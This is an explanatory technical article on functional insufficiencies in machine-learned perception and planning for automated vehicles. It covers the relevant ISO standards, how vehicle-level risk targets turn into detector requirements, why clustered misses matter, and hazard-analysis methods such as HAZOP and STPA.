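# Functional insufficiencies in machine-learned perception and planning for automated driving: causes, data measures and architectural safeguards

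## What a functional insufficiency is and how it leads to harm

A functional insufficiency is an inadequate specification or a technical limitation of a system that can contribute to dangerous vehicle behaviour even though no part of the vehicle has failed. For example, a car may keep its speed towards a stopped vehicle because its camera software does not detect the vehicle against a low sun, even though the camera and computer work and the program runs as its developers built it. The term comes from automotive safety engineering. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), an international standard, covers this class of causes. The abbreviation SOTIF, taken from its title, refers to the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.

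Functional insufficiencies existed before machine learning, since every sensor has a finite range. But the causes that ISO lists (wrong perception of the surroundings, outputs that change too easily with the sensor input, and unexpected decisions) apply in particular to functions that use machine learning. Most automated vehicles now depend on such functions.

### From sensors to steering

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), which presents a method for analysing errors in driving systems, lists four typical functions of these systems: perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and lidar (laser-ranging) returns into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects may go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the vehicle, and control converts the plan into steering,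 braking and acceleration. Errors in one function carry over to the next. If perception leaves out a stopped car, prediction also omits it and planning chooses a path as if the lane were empty.

An end-to-end model merges most or all of these stages into one network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or driving commands. Some of these models also produce object lists. Without an object list, an engineer may find an unsafe path but no record of a missed vehicle.

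Developers train a perception model on labelled examples rather than writing rules for recognising a vehicle. They collect scenes, and human annotators (often with software help) draw and label a box around every vehicle and pedestrian. The model, a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, produces its own boxes. A training program measures how much these differ from the annotators' labels, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Planning and end-to-end models often learn from recorded human driving instead, with the sensor recording as the input and the driver's path as the target.

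Neither procedure guarantees good output in scenes unlike those in the collection. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe two typical shortfalls. A model may react unpredictably to new events, and it may give inconsistent outputs for similar inputs. They also list biased or incomplete training data among the limitations.

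Four terms describe how well a detector does. A false negative is a real object that the detector misses; a false positive is a detection with no such object behind it. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are right:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

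If 100 vehicles are present and a detector reports 95, of which 90 are real, its recall is 90% and its precision about 95%. Developers can usually trade one for the other. The detector gives each candidate object a confidence score, and lowering the threshold for reporting an object lets through more real vehicles but also more false detections. False detections are also dangerous: in an example from ISO 21448, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway, exposing the car to a rear-end collision.

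An average can also hide poor performance in the cases that matter. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them in low sun, and a detector misses half of those 100 but only 1% of the rest. Its overall recall is 98.5%, even though its recall in low sun is 50%.

### Faults and insufficiencies

A functional insufficiency is a limitation that remains even when the hardware and software work as their developers intended. A fault is a defect that makes the system depart from that intent, such as a dead image chip in the camera or a bug that makes the software read feet as metres. Replacing the chip or correcting the code restores the intended behaviour, but such repairs do not remove a functional insufficiency. If a perception model misses a car in bright sun, a new camera of the same type, running the same correctly installed model, will miss it too in the same conditions.

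The boundary between functional insufficiencies and faults is partly a convention. ISO (2022) acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which arise in design or development and are present in every copy of the product. It separates the two because they require different measures. ISO 26262, the older standard for faults, assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses deviations from it.

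A functional insufficiency is either a specification insufficiency or a performance insufficiency. A specification insufficiency is a missing, incomplete or wrong requirement. ISO's example is an adaptive cruise control whose specification of the following distance is incomplete, so the car does not keep a safe gap to the vehicle in front. A performance insufficiency is a limitation in what the system can technically do. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of an object detector whose detection rate for obstacles is too low.

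A missed vehicle can result from an inadequate requirement or from a detector that fails to meet its requirement, and the remedy depends on which it is. A detector that meets a 60-metre range requirement is still inadequate on a road where the vehicle's speed calls for 100 metres. More training towards the same requirement will not help, so the requirement itself has to change. If the requirement is already 100 metres and the detector falls short in low sun, the detector, its training data or its camera needs work. The cause can also lie outside the software, since ISO counts the optical properties of the windscreen among the factors that can matter for a camera.

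### The chain from insufficiency to harm

In the low-sun case, the detector has low recall for backlit vehicles, which is a performance insufficiency. There may also be a specification insufficiency behind it, if nobody wrote down that driving into a low sun is part of the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Neither insufficiency has any effect on most trips.

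Then a triggering condition occurs, which is a combination of circumstances in a driving scenario that activates the insufficiency. In this example, it is a low sun straight ahead and a car stopped in the lane. Czarnecki and Kuwajima count the missed object itself as part of the triggering condition, along with whatever makes it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. They also distinguish circumstances by what they affect. The stopped car affects both the camera image and the possibility of a collision, while its colour can affect only detection. Road friction doesn't affect the image, but it helps determine whether the vehicle can stop in time.

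The detector now produces false negatives, which are the output insufficiency, meaning the wrong or inadequate output of one component. In other cases the output insufficiency would be a bad prediction or an unsafe path. These are harder to define because neither prediction nor planning has a single correct answer to compare with. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example of a prediction error is ruling out a turn by another vehicle when the turn is plausible.

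The vehicle does not brake because planning treats the lane as empty. This is the hazardous behaviour, but it leads to harm only if the stopped car is there and neither a driver nor anyone else prevents the collision in time.

How long the misses last decides a great deal. Czarnecki and Kuwajima worked this out for a vehicle that approaches a stationary one at 15 m/s (54 km/h), starting 117.5 metres away and aiming to stop 5 metres short of it. The constant braking it needs at any moment is

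a = v² / (2d)

where v is its speed and d the distance left to the intended stopping point. At the start this comes to a gentle 1 m/s². They then interrupted the braking for varying times and let the vehicle brake at up to 8 m/s² afterwards, roughly an emergency stop on a dry road. Interruptions that add up to less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a crash in this model, whenever they occur. Beyond about 3.6 seconds the worst case is an impact at more than 10.3 m/s, which falls into S3, the highest of the four severity classes that ISO 26262 uses for injuries.

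The timing of an interruption matters as much as its duration. In one of the runs, two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, and a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment did the same. An early interruption is much less harmful. A vehicle that continues at 15 m/s for the first six seconds covers 90 of its 117.5 metres, but it can still stop in the remaining 27.5 because full braking from that speed takes about 14.

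Recall per image is therefore a poor measure of crash risk on its own. If a detector that processes ten images a second missed an object in each image independently with a probability of one half, it would miss the object in all twenty images of a given two-second period about once in a million times. But misses caused by glare cluster because the sun stays in place from one image to the next, so a two-second run of misses becomes quite possible.

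Engineers can intervene at every link of the chain:

| Link | In the low-sun case | Ways to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | Low recall for backlit vehicles; perhaps no requirement for low sun | Complete the requirement, add backlit scenes to the training data, fit a better camera |
| Triggering condition | Low sun ahead and a car standing in the lane | Exclude such roads at such hours from the ODD |
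| Output insufficiency | False negatives over several seconds | Add a second channel, such as radar; add a runtime monitor that recognises glare |
| Hazardous behaviour | No braking | Check the planned path independently, slow down in poor visibility, bring the vehicle to a stable stop |
| Harm | Rear-end collision with injuries | An attentive driver brakes; seat belts reduce the injuries |

A channel is a chain of sensors and software that can independently produce a view of the scene or a driving plan. A runtime monitor is a component that checks, while the vehicle drives, whether a model's inputs or outputs are reliable. The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state in the fourth row.

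Each of these breaks has insufficiencies of its own. Suppose the added radar's software discards echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and signs. The radar then misses the stopped car too, though for a different reason than the camera. ISO calls an insufficiency single-point if it leads to hazardous behaviour by itself, and multiple-point if it does so only together with insufficiencies of other elements. Adding the radar has changed the camera's insufficiency from single-point to multiple-point. This is an improvement, but its size depends on how often the camera and radar both fail in the same scene.

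The human driver can also fail as a safeguard. In Level 2 systems, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. ISO describes such a car with a camera that monitors the driver's attention. Harm occurs in this example only if one triggering condition leads the car onto a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and a second triggering condition keeps the camera from detecting the inattention.

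A current American case is similar. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, which relies on cameras and needs a supervising driver. NHTSA is examining whether FSD fails to detect that poor visibility has degraded its performance, and so fails to warn the driver. The summary of that first stage lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the conditions at issue include sun glare, fog and dust, and in some crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The case therefore involves two suspected insufficiencies, one in perception and one in the monitor meant to detect that failure. The case is still open. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA told Tesla that the case had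 moved up to an engineering analysis and asked for more data.

### Known and unknown scenarios

All this assumes that the developers have considered low sun. ISO 21448 sorts the driving scenarios in a system's ODD by whether the developers know the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. Patel and colleagues list the resulting classes as known and not hazardous (area 1), known and hazardous (area 2), unknown and hazardous (area 3), and unknown and not hazardous (area 4). The aim of SOTIF work is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until their remaining risk is acceptable.

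The low-sun scenario starts in area 3 and moves to area 2 when a test drive, a simulation or a crash reveals it. Discovery alone doesn't make any car safer, so the scenario moves to area 1 only after the developers have improved the detector, added a safeguard or restricted the ODD, and have tested the result.

Area 3 is harder to judge because nobody can list its contents. Developers can only search for them and estimate the remaining risk. ISO has them first set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics. They then set a validation target, such as a given number of hours of endurance driving without hazardous behaviour, and use it to argue that the system meets the criterion.

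### Three standards

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how well people can control it, then use these ratings to determine how strict the development must be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the standard as fault-oriented and notes that it requires evidence down to single software components, including software safety requirements and verification of each unit.

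ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse in functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to judge the surroundings. The 2022 edition replaced a preliminary 2019 document, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a chapter on what manufacturers must monitor once customers are using the function.

Learned components fit neither standard well. An engineer can check a conventional program unit by unit against its requirements, but no single line or unit of a neural network defines what a vehicle is. The network's behavior depends on its training data, so the choice of data serves partly as a specification. ISO 21448 includes insufficiencies of AI algorithms in its scope, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima found that it lacks the concepts to specify hazardous errors, such as a sequence of false negatives that ends in a crash.

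ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts and extends both older standards for AI components. It adds a causal model of AI errors, a method for deriving safety requirements for a trained model, and guidance on data, testing, safety analysis and operation. UL, a certification company, illustrates the causal model with a training set that lacks a certain kind of animal because the data specification was incomplete. An animal of that kind on the road is the triggering condition, and the incomplete specification is the specification insufficiency that caused the gap in the data.

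The scopes of the three standards overlap only partly. An engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but outside ISO 21448, because it does not have to interpret the vehicle's surroundings. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's state of charge, therefore uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. All three standards apply to an automated vehicle with a learned camera detector.

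ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for a project-specific assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI component is safe enough. It does not give developers a checklist, because ISO considers detailed requirements impossible when AI has so many uses and the technology changes so quickly. Other standards cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the division of labour between the two older standards, arguing that treating insufficiencies separately from faults forces developers to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. It also finds ISO 21448 vague about how to turn an acceptable accident rate for the whole vehicle into a performance figure that a single component can be tested against. The second objection is more serious for anyone who has to set a recall requirement for a detector.

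The third standard, ISO/PAS 8800, is provisional. ISO lists it as due for revision, and in October 2026 ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), a project for the definitions and concepts of a planned multi-part series.

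## Setting requirements for a trained component

A requirement for a trained component should follow from the rate of harm that developers accept for the whole vehicle. ISO 21448 is vague about this step. It mentions performance targets for single elements, such as a limit on how often a sensor reports an object that does not exist, but Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that it never defines the term. Aviation has a similar gap. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) reports that several aviation guidelines give no examples of turning a system's safety objectives into requirements for one item, and that they do not apply to items with machine learning.

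### From a crash rate to missed frames

The accepted rate is a policy judgement. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles for choosing it. One is that the function should be at least as safe as a competent human driver or the system it replaces. Another is that the remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

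Developers then divide the accepted rate among driving situations, keeping part of it in reserve for situations they have overlooked. For each situation they use

P(hazardous behaviour and exposure) = P(hazardous behaviour given exposure) × P(exposure)

Exposure means that the vehicle is in a situation where the behaviour can cause harm, such as an approach to a stopped vehicle. Suppose developers accept one crash of this kind per 10 million kilometres, and field data show one such approach every 100 kilometres. The vehicle then makes 100,000 approaches for every accepted crash, so a hazardous loss of braking may occur in at most 1 approach in 100,000. This limit assumes that every hazardous loss of braking causes a crash. Czarnecki and Kuwajima make the same cautious assumption because a tighter estimate is hard to establish.

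A detector test cannot measure "hazardous loss of braking" directly. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's error model, STEAM, therefore describes hazardous behaviour and the errors behind it as patterns over time. Their method, MoSAFE, starts with the pattern at the vehicle and works backwards through the software until it reaches the trained component. In the braking case described earlier (15 m/s, with a stopped vehicle 117.5 metres ahead), the total braking time lost determines the worst possible outcome:

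| Braking time lost | Highest possible impact speed | Highest possible severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No contact | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0: no injuries |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1: light or moderate injuries |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2: severe injuries, survival probable |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3: life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain |

The classes are conservative because they equate the occupants' change in speed with the impact speed. When two cars of equal mass collide, the change is only about half the impact speed.

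An undisturbed approach takes 15 seconds, or 150 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Fewer than 19 interrupted steps cannot cause a crash, but 36 or more could cause one in class S3. Developers can therefore limit the probability of 19 or more interrupted steps and set a stricter limit on the probability of 36 or more.

The next step back is the tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next. The planner in this example brakes as required whenever the tracker reports the stopped vehicle, so a braking step is lost only when the tracker does not report it. The tracker drops a vehicle only after the detector misses it in several consecutive frames. It can compensate for some of the detector's misses and adds none of its own, so 19 lost braking steps require at least 19 missed frames. The requirement on the detector is now a limit on how often it misses the vehicle in 19 or more of 150 frames.

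This derivation makes the simplifying assumption that one missed frame loses at most one braking step. Software and brakes need time to react, so the actual loss can be greater. In simulated highway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) removed the vehicle ahead from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

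Czarnecki and Kuwajima included such delays when they checked their method on a real driving-software stack in a simulator. Their model, adjusted to the simulated car, predicted that 7 missed frames would be harmless, or 16 if the tracker had already picked up the stopped vehicle and could bridge 9 of them. They then removed the stopped vehicle from the detector's output at the worst moment, in 100 runs for each number of missed frames. No runs ended in a crash with 23 missed frames, 17% did with 24, and all did with 27. The predictions were too low mainly because the model assumed the car would accelerate as hard as it could whenever it lost sight of the obstacle.

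The requirement for this vehicle therefore became a limit on the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 consecutive frames, the length of its braking manoeuvre. The threshold of 24 has little margin, since 100 runs without a crash are still consistent with a crash probability of up to about 3%. It also applies only to one vehicle and one set of software. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a similar stopped-car case in which the tracker also bridges 9 misses, but just 5 further misses lead to a crash.

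Distance errors, speed errors and false alarms need limits as well as misses. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups misses with distance and speed errors that make a dangerous situation look safe, and groups false alarms with errors that make a safe situation look dangerous. Distance errors can do little harm, however. In the braking case, a car that overestimated the remaining distance twofold would brake at only half the required level throughout, yet it would overshoot its stopping point by less than 2 metres, within the 5-metre gap it had planned to leave. This is because the planner keeps correcting as the gap closes, which it cannot do for a vehicle that perception has missed.

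### Why the average miss rate is not enough

A detector with 95% recall misses the object in 5% of frames. If it misses each frame independently of the others, it will miss about 7.5 of the 150 frames in an average approach. The binomial distribution then gives the dangerous pattern, 19 or more misses in one approach, in about 2 approaches in 10,000. If the same 5% instead makes up whole approaches, because the detector never recognises a certain kind of trailer, the dangerous pattern occurs in 1 approach in 20, about 260 times as often with the same recall.

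Neither detector meets the limit of 1 in 100,000 from the example above. A recall of 96% would just meet it if misses were independent. If each miss lasts a whole approach, recall has to be 99.999%. A recall requirement therefore also needs a limit on how misses cluster.

Real detectors lie between these extremes, since misses cluster when their cause lasts, as glare does. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example in which a tracker puts the probability that a car exists at 99.9%, then gets no detection of it for three frames. If the tracker wrongly treats misses as independent, with a 5% chance in each frame, the probability falls to 11%. If it allows for lasting misses, the probability falls only to 87.5%. Distance errors probably cluster too. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020)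 expects overestimates at neighbouring moments to occur together.

An engineer can vary the miss rate and the average length of a miss separately. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the perception of an open-source driving system with an error model in a simulator, where each object switches at random between detected and missed. One parameter sets the share of time an object spends in each state, and another sets how long it stays there on average, so the same miss rate can mean many short gaps or a few long ones. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) used a similar model to design a cruise control that tolerates misses. The design required knowing the switching rates beforehand, though, and these can change with weather, traffic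 and light.

There are two ways to get from test data to the probability of a dangerous sequence. *The missing link* (2021), a template for safety arguments about perception, uses a formula that bounds this probability from the rates of simpler single-frame errors. The formula can differ between conditions, since rain, for example, may cause errors to cluster. Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate the frequency of the whole sequence directly. They divide the test recordings by vehicle type, road layout and weather, estimate the frequency in each group, and weight it by how often the vehicle meets those conditions in operation. This method requires no assumption about whether errors are independent and no knowledge of what causes the misses. But it needs recordings of many complete approaches, which are much scarcer than single frames.

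### The stop-sign case

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, works through a full chain of requirements for a camera-based road sign detector. The analysis of the vehicle sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the vehicle encounters over that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign.

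The detector sees each sign in many frames, and a separate decision component judges when it has enough evidence to stop. The system's designers specify how many detections it needs. They also work out how early it needs them, assuming a maximum speed and poor braking on a bad road. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

- The detector must find a stop sign on the vehicle's path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
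- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one in more than 99% of frames.
- It must locate stop signs to within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Converting the first vehicle requirement to a per-frame rate loses the distinction between a sign missed in some frames and a sign missed in all of them. A detector that finds 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth meets the 95% figure. If a car with this detector passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it misses five of them entirely. The vehicle requirement concerns missed signs, so the detector also needs a limit per sign, such as a minimum number of detections before the last safe braking point.

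The second requirement depends heavily on the rest of the system. At ten frames a second, an error rate of 1% amounts to one false stop sign every ten seconds on average. That is tolerable only if the decision component waits for several matching detections or checks each detection against other information. Hawkins mentions the vehicle's GPS position as an example of such information.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one, that the detector's mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs must be at least 0.90. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold falls. mAP is the mean of average precision over all object classes, so for a single class the two are the same. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps sufficiently with the annotators' box. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area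 the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

A score of 0.90 does not guarantee any of the three safety requirements:

- **Missed signs.** A detector that finds 92% of the signs and reports nothing false scores 0.92, yet it falls short of 95%. The score guarantees only that recall reaches 90% at some threshold, which need not be the one the vehicle uses.
- **False signs.** If a detector gives every real sign a higher confidence than any false one, its score can be close to 1. With too lenient a threshold, it may still report a false sign in 3% of the empty frames.
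- **Position.** Overlap in the image is not distance on the road. If the software judges distance by the height of the box, a box 1.5% too small places a sign at 80 metres about 1.2 metres too far away. An overlap threshold of 0.5, common in detection benchmarks, would accept a centred box only 71% of the correct height. That would put the sign 33 metres too far away.

Hawkins acknowledges that someone must justify the threshold and, for position, asks developers to show that an overlap poor enough to fail the score also violates the distance requirement. Safety requires the converse, that every box good enough to pass is also within 1.2 metres. Hawkins also has developers choose among the models that pass by comparing their missed and false detections, so the score does not settle the balance between these errors either. The score is convenient for discarding weak candidates during development,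 but the final test should measure the three requirements separately, at the threshold the vehicle will use.

A second model requirement applies the same score across ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and obstruction of or damage to the sign. Hawkins's data requirements and a fog test build on this requirement.

Composite scores also ignore which object the detector misses. *EPSM* (2025) describes a car approaching an intersection while its perception misses one vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while a score that accounts for the danger from each object falls from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 frames. This is one scenario chosen to make the point, and *EPSM* reports that performance and safety correlate strongly in most others. A safety requirement still has to cover the exceptions, and *TRIM*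 (2026) adds that planning gets no sign that anything is missing.

A better composite metric may help, but any weighting needs a justification. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) weights accuracy and precision equally in its detection and tracking scores. This choice would still need evidence that it reflects the risk of a crash.

A requirement that limits false detections also needs to limit misses, because a detector can reduce false detections by rejecting every detection it is unsure of. Patel and Jung tested lidar detectors against a limit of 1% on the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated per frame and averaged. A frame with no accepted detections counted as free of error. When they carried rejection thresholds over from one condition to another, the thresholds that met the limit in the new condition kept at most 29%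 of the correct detections.

Both limits should also apply to each condition separately. On KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, 34% of the nearby car detections were wrong before any rejection, compared with 76% of the distant ones. An average over the two depends mostly on how many distant cars the recordings contain.

### Gaps in the specification

Some concepts are harder to define than the stopped vehicles and stop signs discussed so far. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, a person going on foot, excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them but raises other questions, such as whether to count a cyclist or someone inside a parked car.

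Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that rules can only partly define such human categories and that people also need examples to convey them. This is one reason developers train detectors instead of programming them. Salay and Czarnecki also reviewed the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends and found that only about half still apply without a specification.

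*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* counts the dataset as part of the specification. This is compatible with Salay and Czarnecki's argument that a dataset cannot replace a specification, because a specification covers every possible case while a dataset covers only those it contains. If the dataset is the only specification, a group of people missing from the data is also missing from the standard engineers use to check the data. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) proposes a more general requirement, that perception should detect all and only the things that affect driving decisions, but concedes that nobody knows how to state this formally.

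"Drivable" is at least as difficult to define. A gravel verge is drivable only in an emergency, and a lane behind a row of cones is physically clear but closed. Even the start of a work zone is uncertain. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested a system that recognises when a car approaches and enters road works. It describes the boundaries as inherently ambiguous and reports that annotators place them differently. With a tolerance of one second either way, the system's recall for these transitions was 43% and its precision 19%. Some of this poor performance is plainly the system's fault, but the results don't show how much. A requirement has to specify where the zone begins, for instance at the first warning sign, or how much disagreement is acceptable.

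Requirements for planning work better as limits on behaviour, such as a minimum gap or a stopping point, than as a path to reproduce. When a delivery van blocks the lane, a car can wait or pass it, and both may be safe. If developers score a planner by its distance from the path a human driver took, they penalise it for safely choosing the other option. They may also barely penalise a small deviation that brings the car too close to a cyclist.

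MoSAFE's braking case uses a simple rule for how hard to brake, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima can show that a car following the rule stops in time. They accept that the method does not carry over to systems made up mainly of neural networks. The stages of such systems exchange numbers that people cannot interpret, so there is often no list of objects to which a limit on missed frames could apply.

A component may also have no safety requirement because its developers rated it as irrelevant to safety. In ISO 26262, combinations of low severity, exposure and difficulty of control are rated QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality processes are enough. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm show how this rating can go wrong in hands-off driving, where the driver supervises the car but may let go of the wheel on motorways. A perception module decides whether the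 car is on a motorway.

In their example, the car is outside its ODD, on a similar road close to a motorway. The module wrongly locates it on the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then follows a wrongly calculated path out of its lane and collides with something. The ISO 26262 analysis rates the unintended activation QM because the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is allowed. Abbaspour and colleagues reply that a driver may not know the exact conditions. An ISO 21448 analysis gives the same severity and controllability, but that standard requires the remaining risk to be assessed whenever both values are above zero, so the module does need requirements.

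The requirements they derive, which they present as a proof of concept, show again how much the form of a figure matters. The module must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It also calculates a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy at that rate allows 180 errors an hour, 1,800 times as many as the ten-hour limit allows. Even one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. Their example target for the whole vehicle is one undesired event per million kilometres, so meeting it would also require demonstrating that no more than one false classification in a thousand leads to such an event.

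### Partial specifications

Engineers may still be able to state some properties of a concept that nobody can define completely. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) divides the requirements for detecting pedestrians into two documents. One describes the concept, including poses, activities, clothing, lighting and how much of a person other objects may hide. The other sets the detection range, permissible uncertainty and timing for each driving scenario. The first document will never be complete, but engineers can compare a dataset with it to find what the dataset lacks.

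Salay and Czarnecki look for formal constraints, which they call partial specifications, that every input-output pair must satisfy. A necessary condition applies to every member of a class, for example that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. A sufficient condition identifies some members, for example a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. Some constraints concern context, such as the rule that a figure in a shop window does not count as a pedestrian because it may be a mannequin.

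An invariant is a change to the input that must leave the output unchanged. If F is the detector's yes-or-no answer and g a change to the image I, such as shifting it by one pixel or adding snow, then

F(g(I)) = F(I)

for every image. Engineers can test this on images without labels, because they compare the detector only with itself. They can also use partial specifications to find invalid training examples, to steer the training or to reject implausible outputs on the road.

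These constraints are weaker than they look. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had put the height limit at 9 feet and used it to filter out false detections. Such a filter cannot recover a pedestrian the detector has missed, and it would discard a real person on stilts. A detector that never reports anybody satisfies both the height limit and every invariant. The sufficient condition would rule out that detector, but it defines a pedestrian in terms of legs, arms and heads, which are just as hard to define in pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest a model of the body as connected parts, which a program can compare with an image, though engineers would still have to train part of the model on examples.

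Developers can sometimes avoid specifying a difficult concept such as "pedestrian". A requirement to detect every obstacle covers pedestrians too, and Salay and Czarnecki think it can be specified well enough for conventional software using lidar and radar. This requirement is enough if the car only has to avoid hitting things, although the car may also brake for a drifting plastic bag. But the car needs to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles if it has to choose which of two obstacles to hit, or predict that a figure at the kerb is about to step into the road.

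## Finding the conditions that trigger wrong outputs

Engineers have to identify the conditions in which a detector fails to find pedestrians at a required distance, such as 60 metres. ISO 21448 requires developers to search for such triggering conditions and to analyse the insufficiencies that they activate. Some search methods start from the design, before a vehicle exists, while others need recordings, a simulator or cars on a road. Each method misses different conditions, so developers need several.

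### Working from the design

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to the intended output of each system function, then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For the function "report the pedestrian's position", "no" means the system misses the pedestrian and "late" means the report arrives too late for braking. The team then lists circumstances that could cause these errors, such as dark clothing or a parked van. The guide words keep the team from skipping a kind of deviation, but the circumstances still come from the team's experience. HAZOP also examines one function at a time, so it can miss harm that arises when two functions work as intended but are incompatible.

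System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) addresses such interactions by treating the vehicle as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because a controller omits it, gives it wrongly, too early or too late, or keeps it up for too long or not long enough. A loss scenario is an account of how this happens.

Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied STPA to a Level 4 vehicle, which drives itself within its ODD without a supervising driver. They started from a single hazard, the car coming too close to a pedestrian, and derived two hazardous behaviours from it, failing to stop for a pedestrian in the car's lane and leaving the lane towards a pedestrian nearby. From these they identified 14 unsafe control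 actions. They set aside two that involved mistakes by a remote operator and wrote 103 loss scenarios for the other 12.

Only 55 of the 103 scenarios could involve a triggering condition. The rest mainly described faults in control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers. For the 55, Graubohm and colleagues listed 18 triggering conditions, such as low sun, rain and a dirty vehicle, and named the insufficiency that connects each condition to a scenario. Some conditions applied to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible conditions.

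STPA helps least with the last step, deriving triggering conditions from scenarios. Graubohm and colleagues found its instructions too vague to produce a list of these conditions and had to add a step. STPA also takes hazards as given instead of finding them. If the team overlooks a hazardous behaviour, it also misses every control action and condition associated with it, and no later step reveals the gap. For example, the two behaviours in this study do not obviously cover a stationary car that sets off while someone is crossing in front of it.

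Language models can draft parts of an STPA. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) used one to generate 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's automatic brakes, a worked example from the STPA handbook. Human reviewers judged 78% of the actions and 98% of the scenarios correct and useful. The 98% looks generous, since one of the scenarios printed in the paper is the structural failure of a wing, which has no evident connection to the brakes. Neither figure measures how many scenarios the model missed, and its training data may well have included the handbook.

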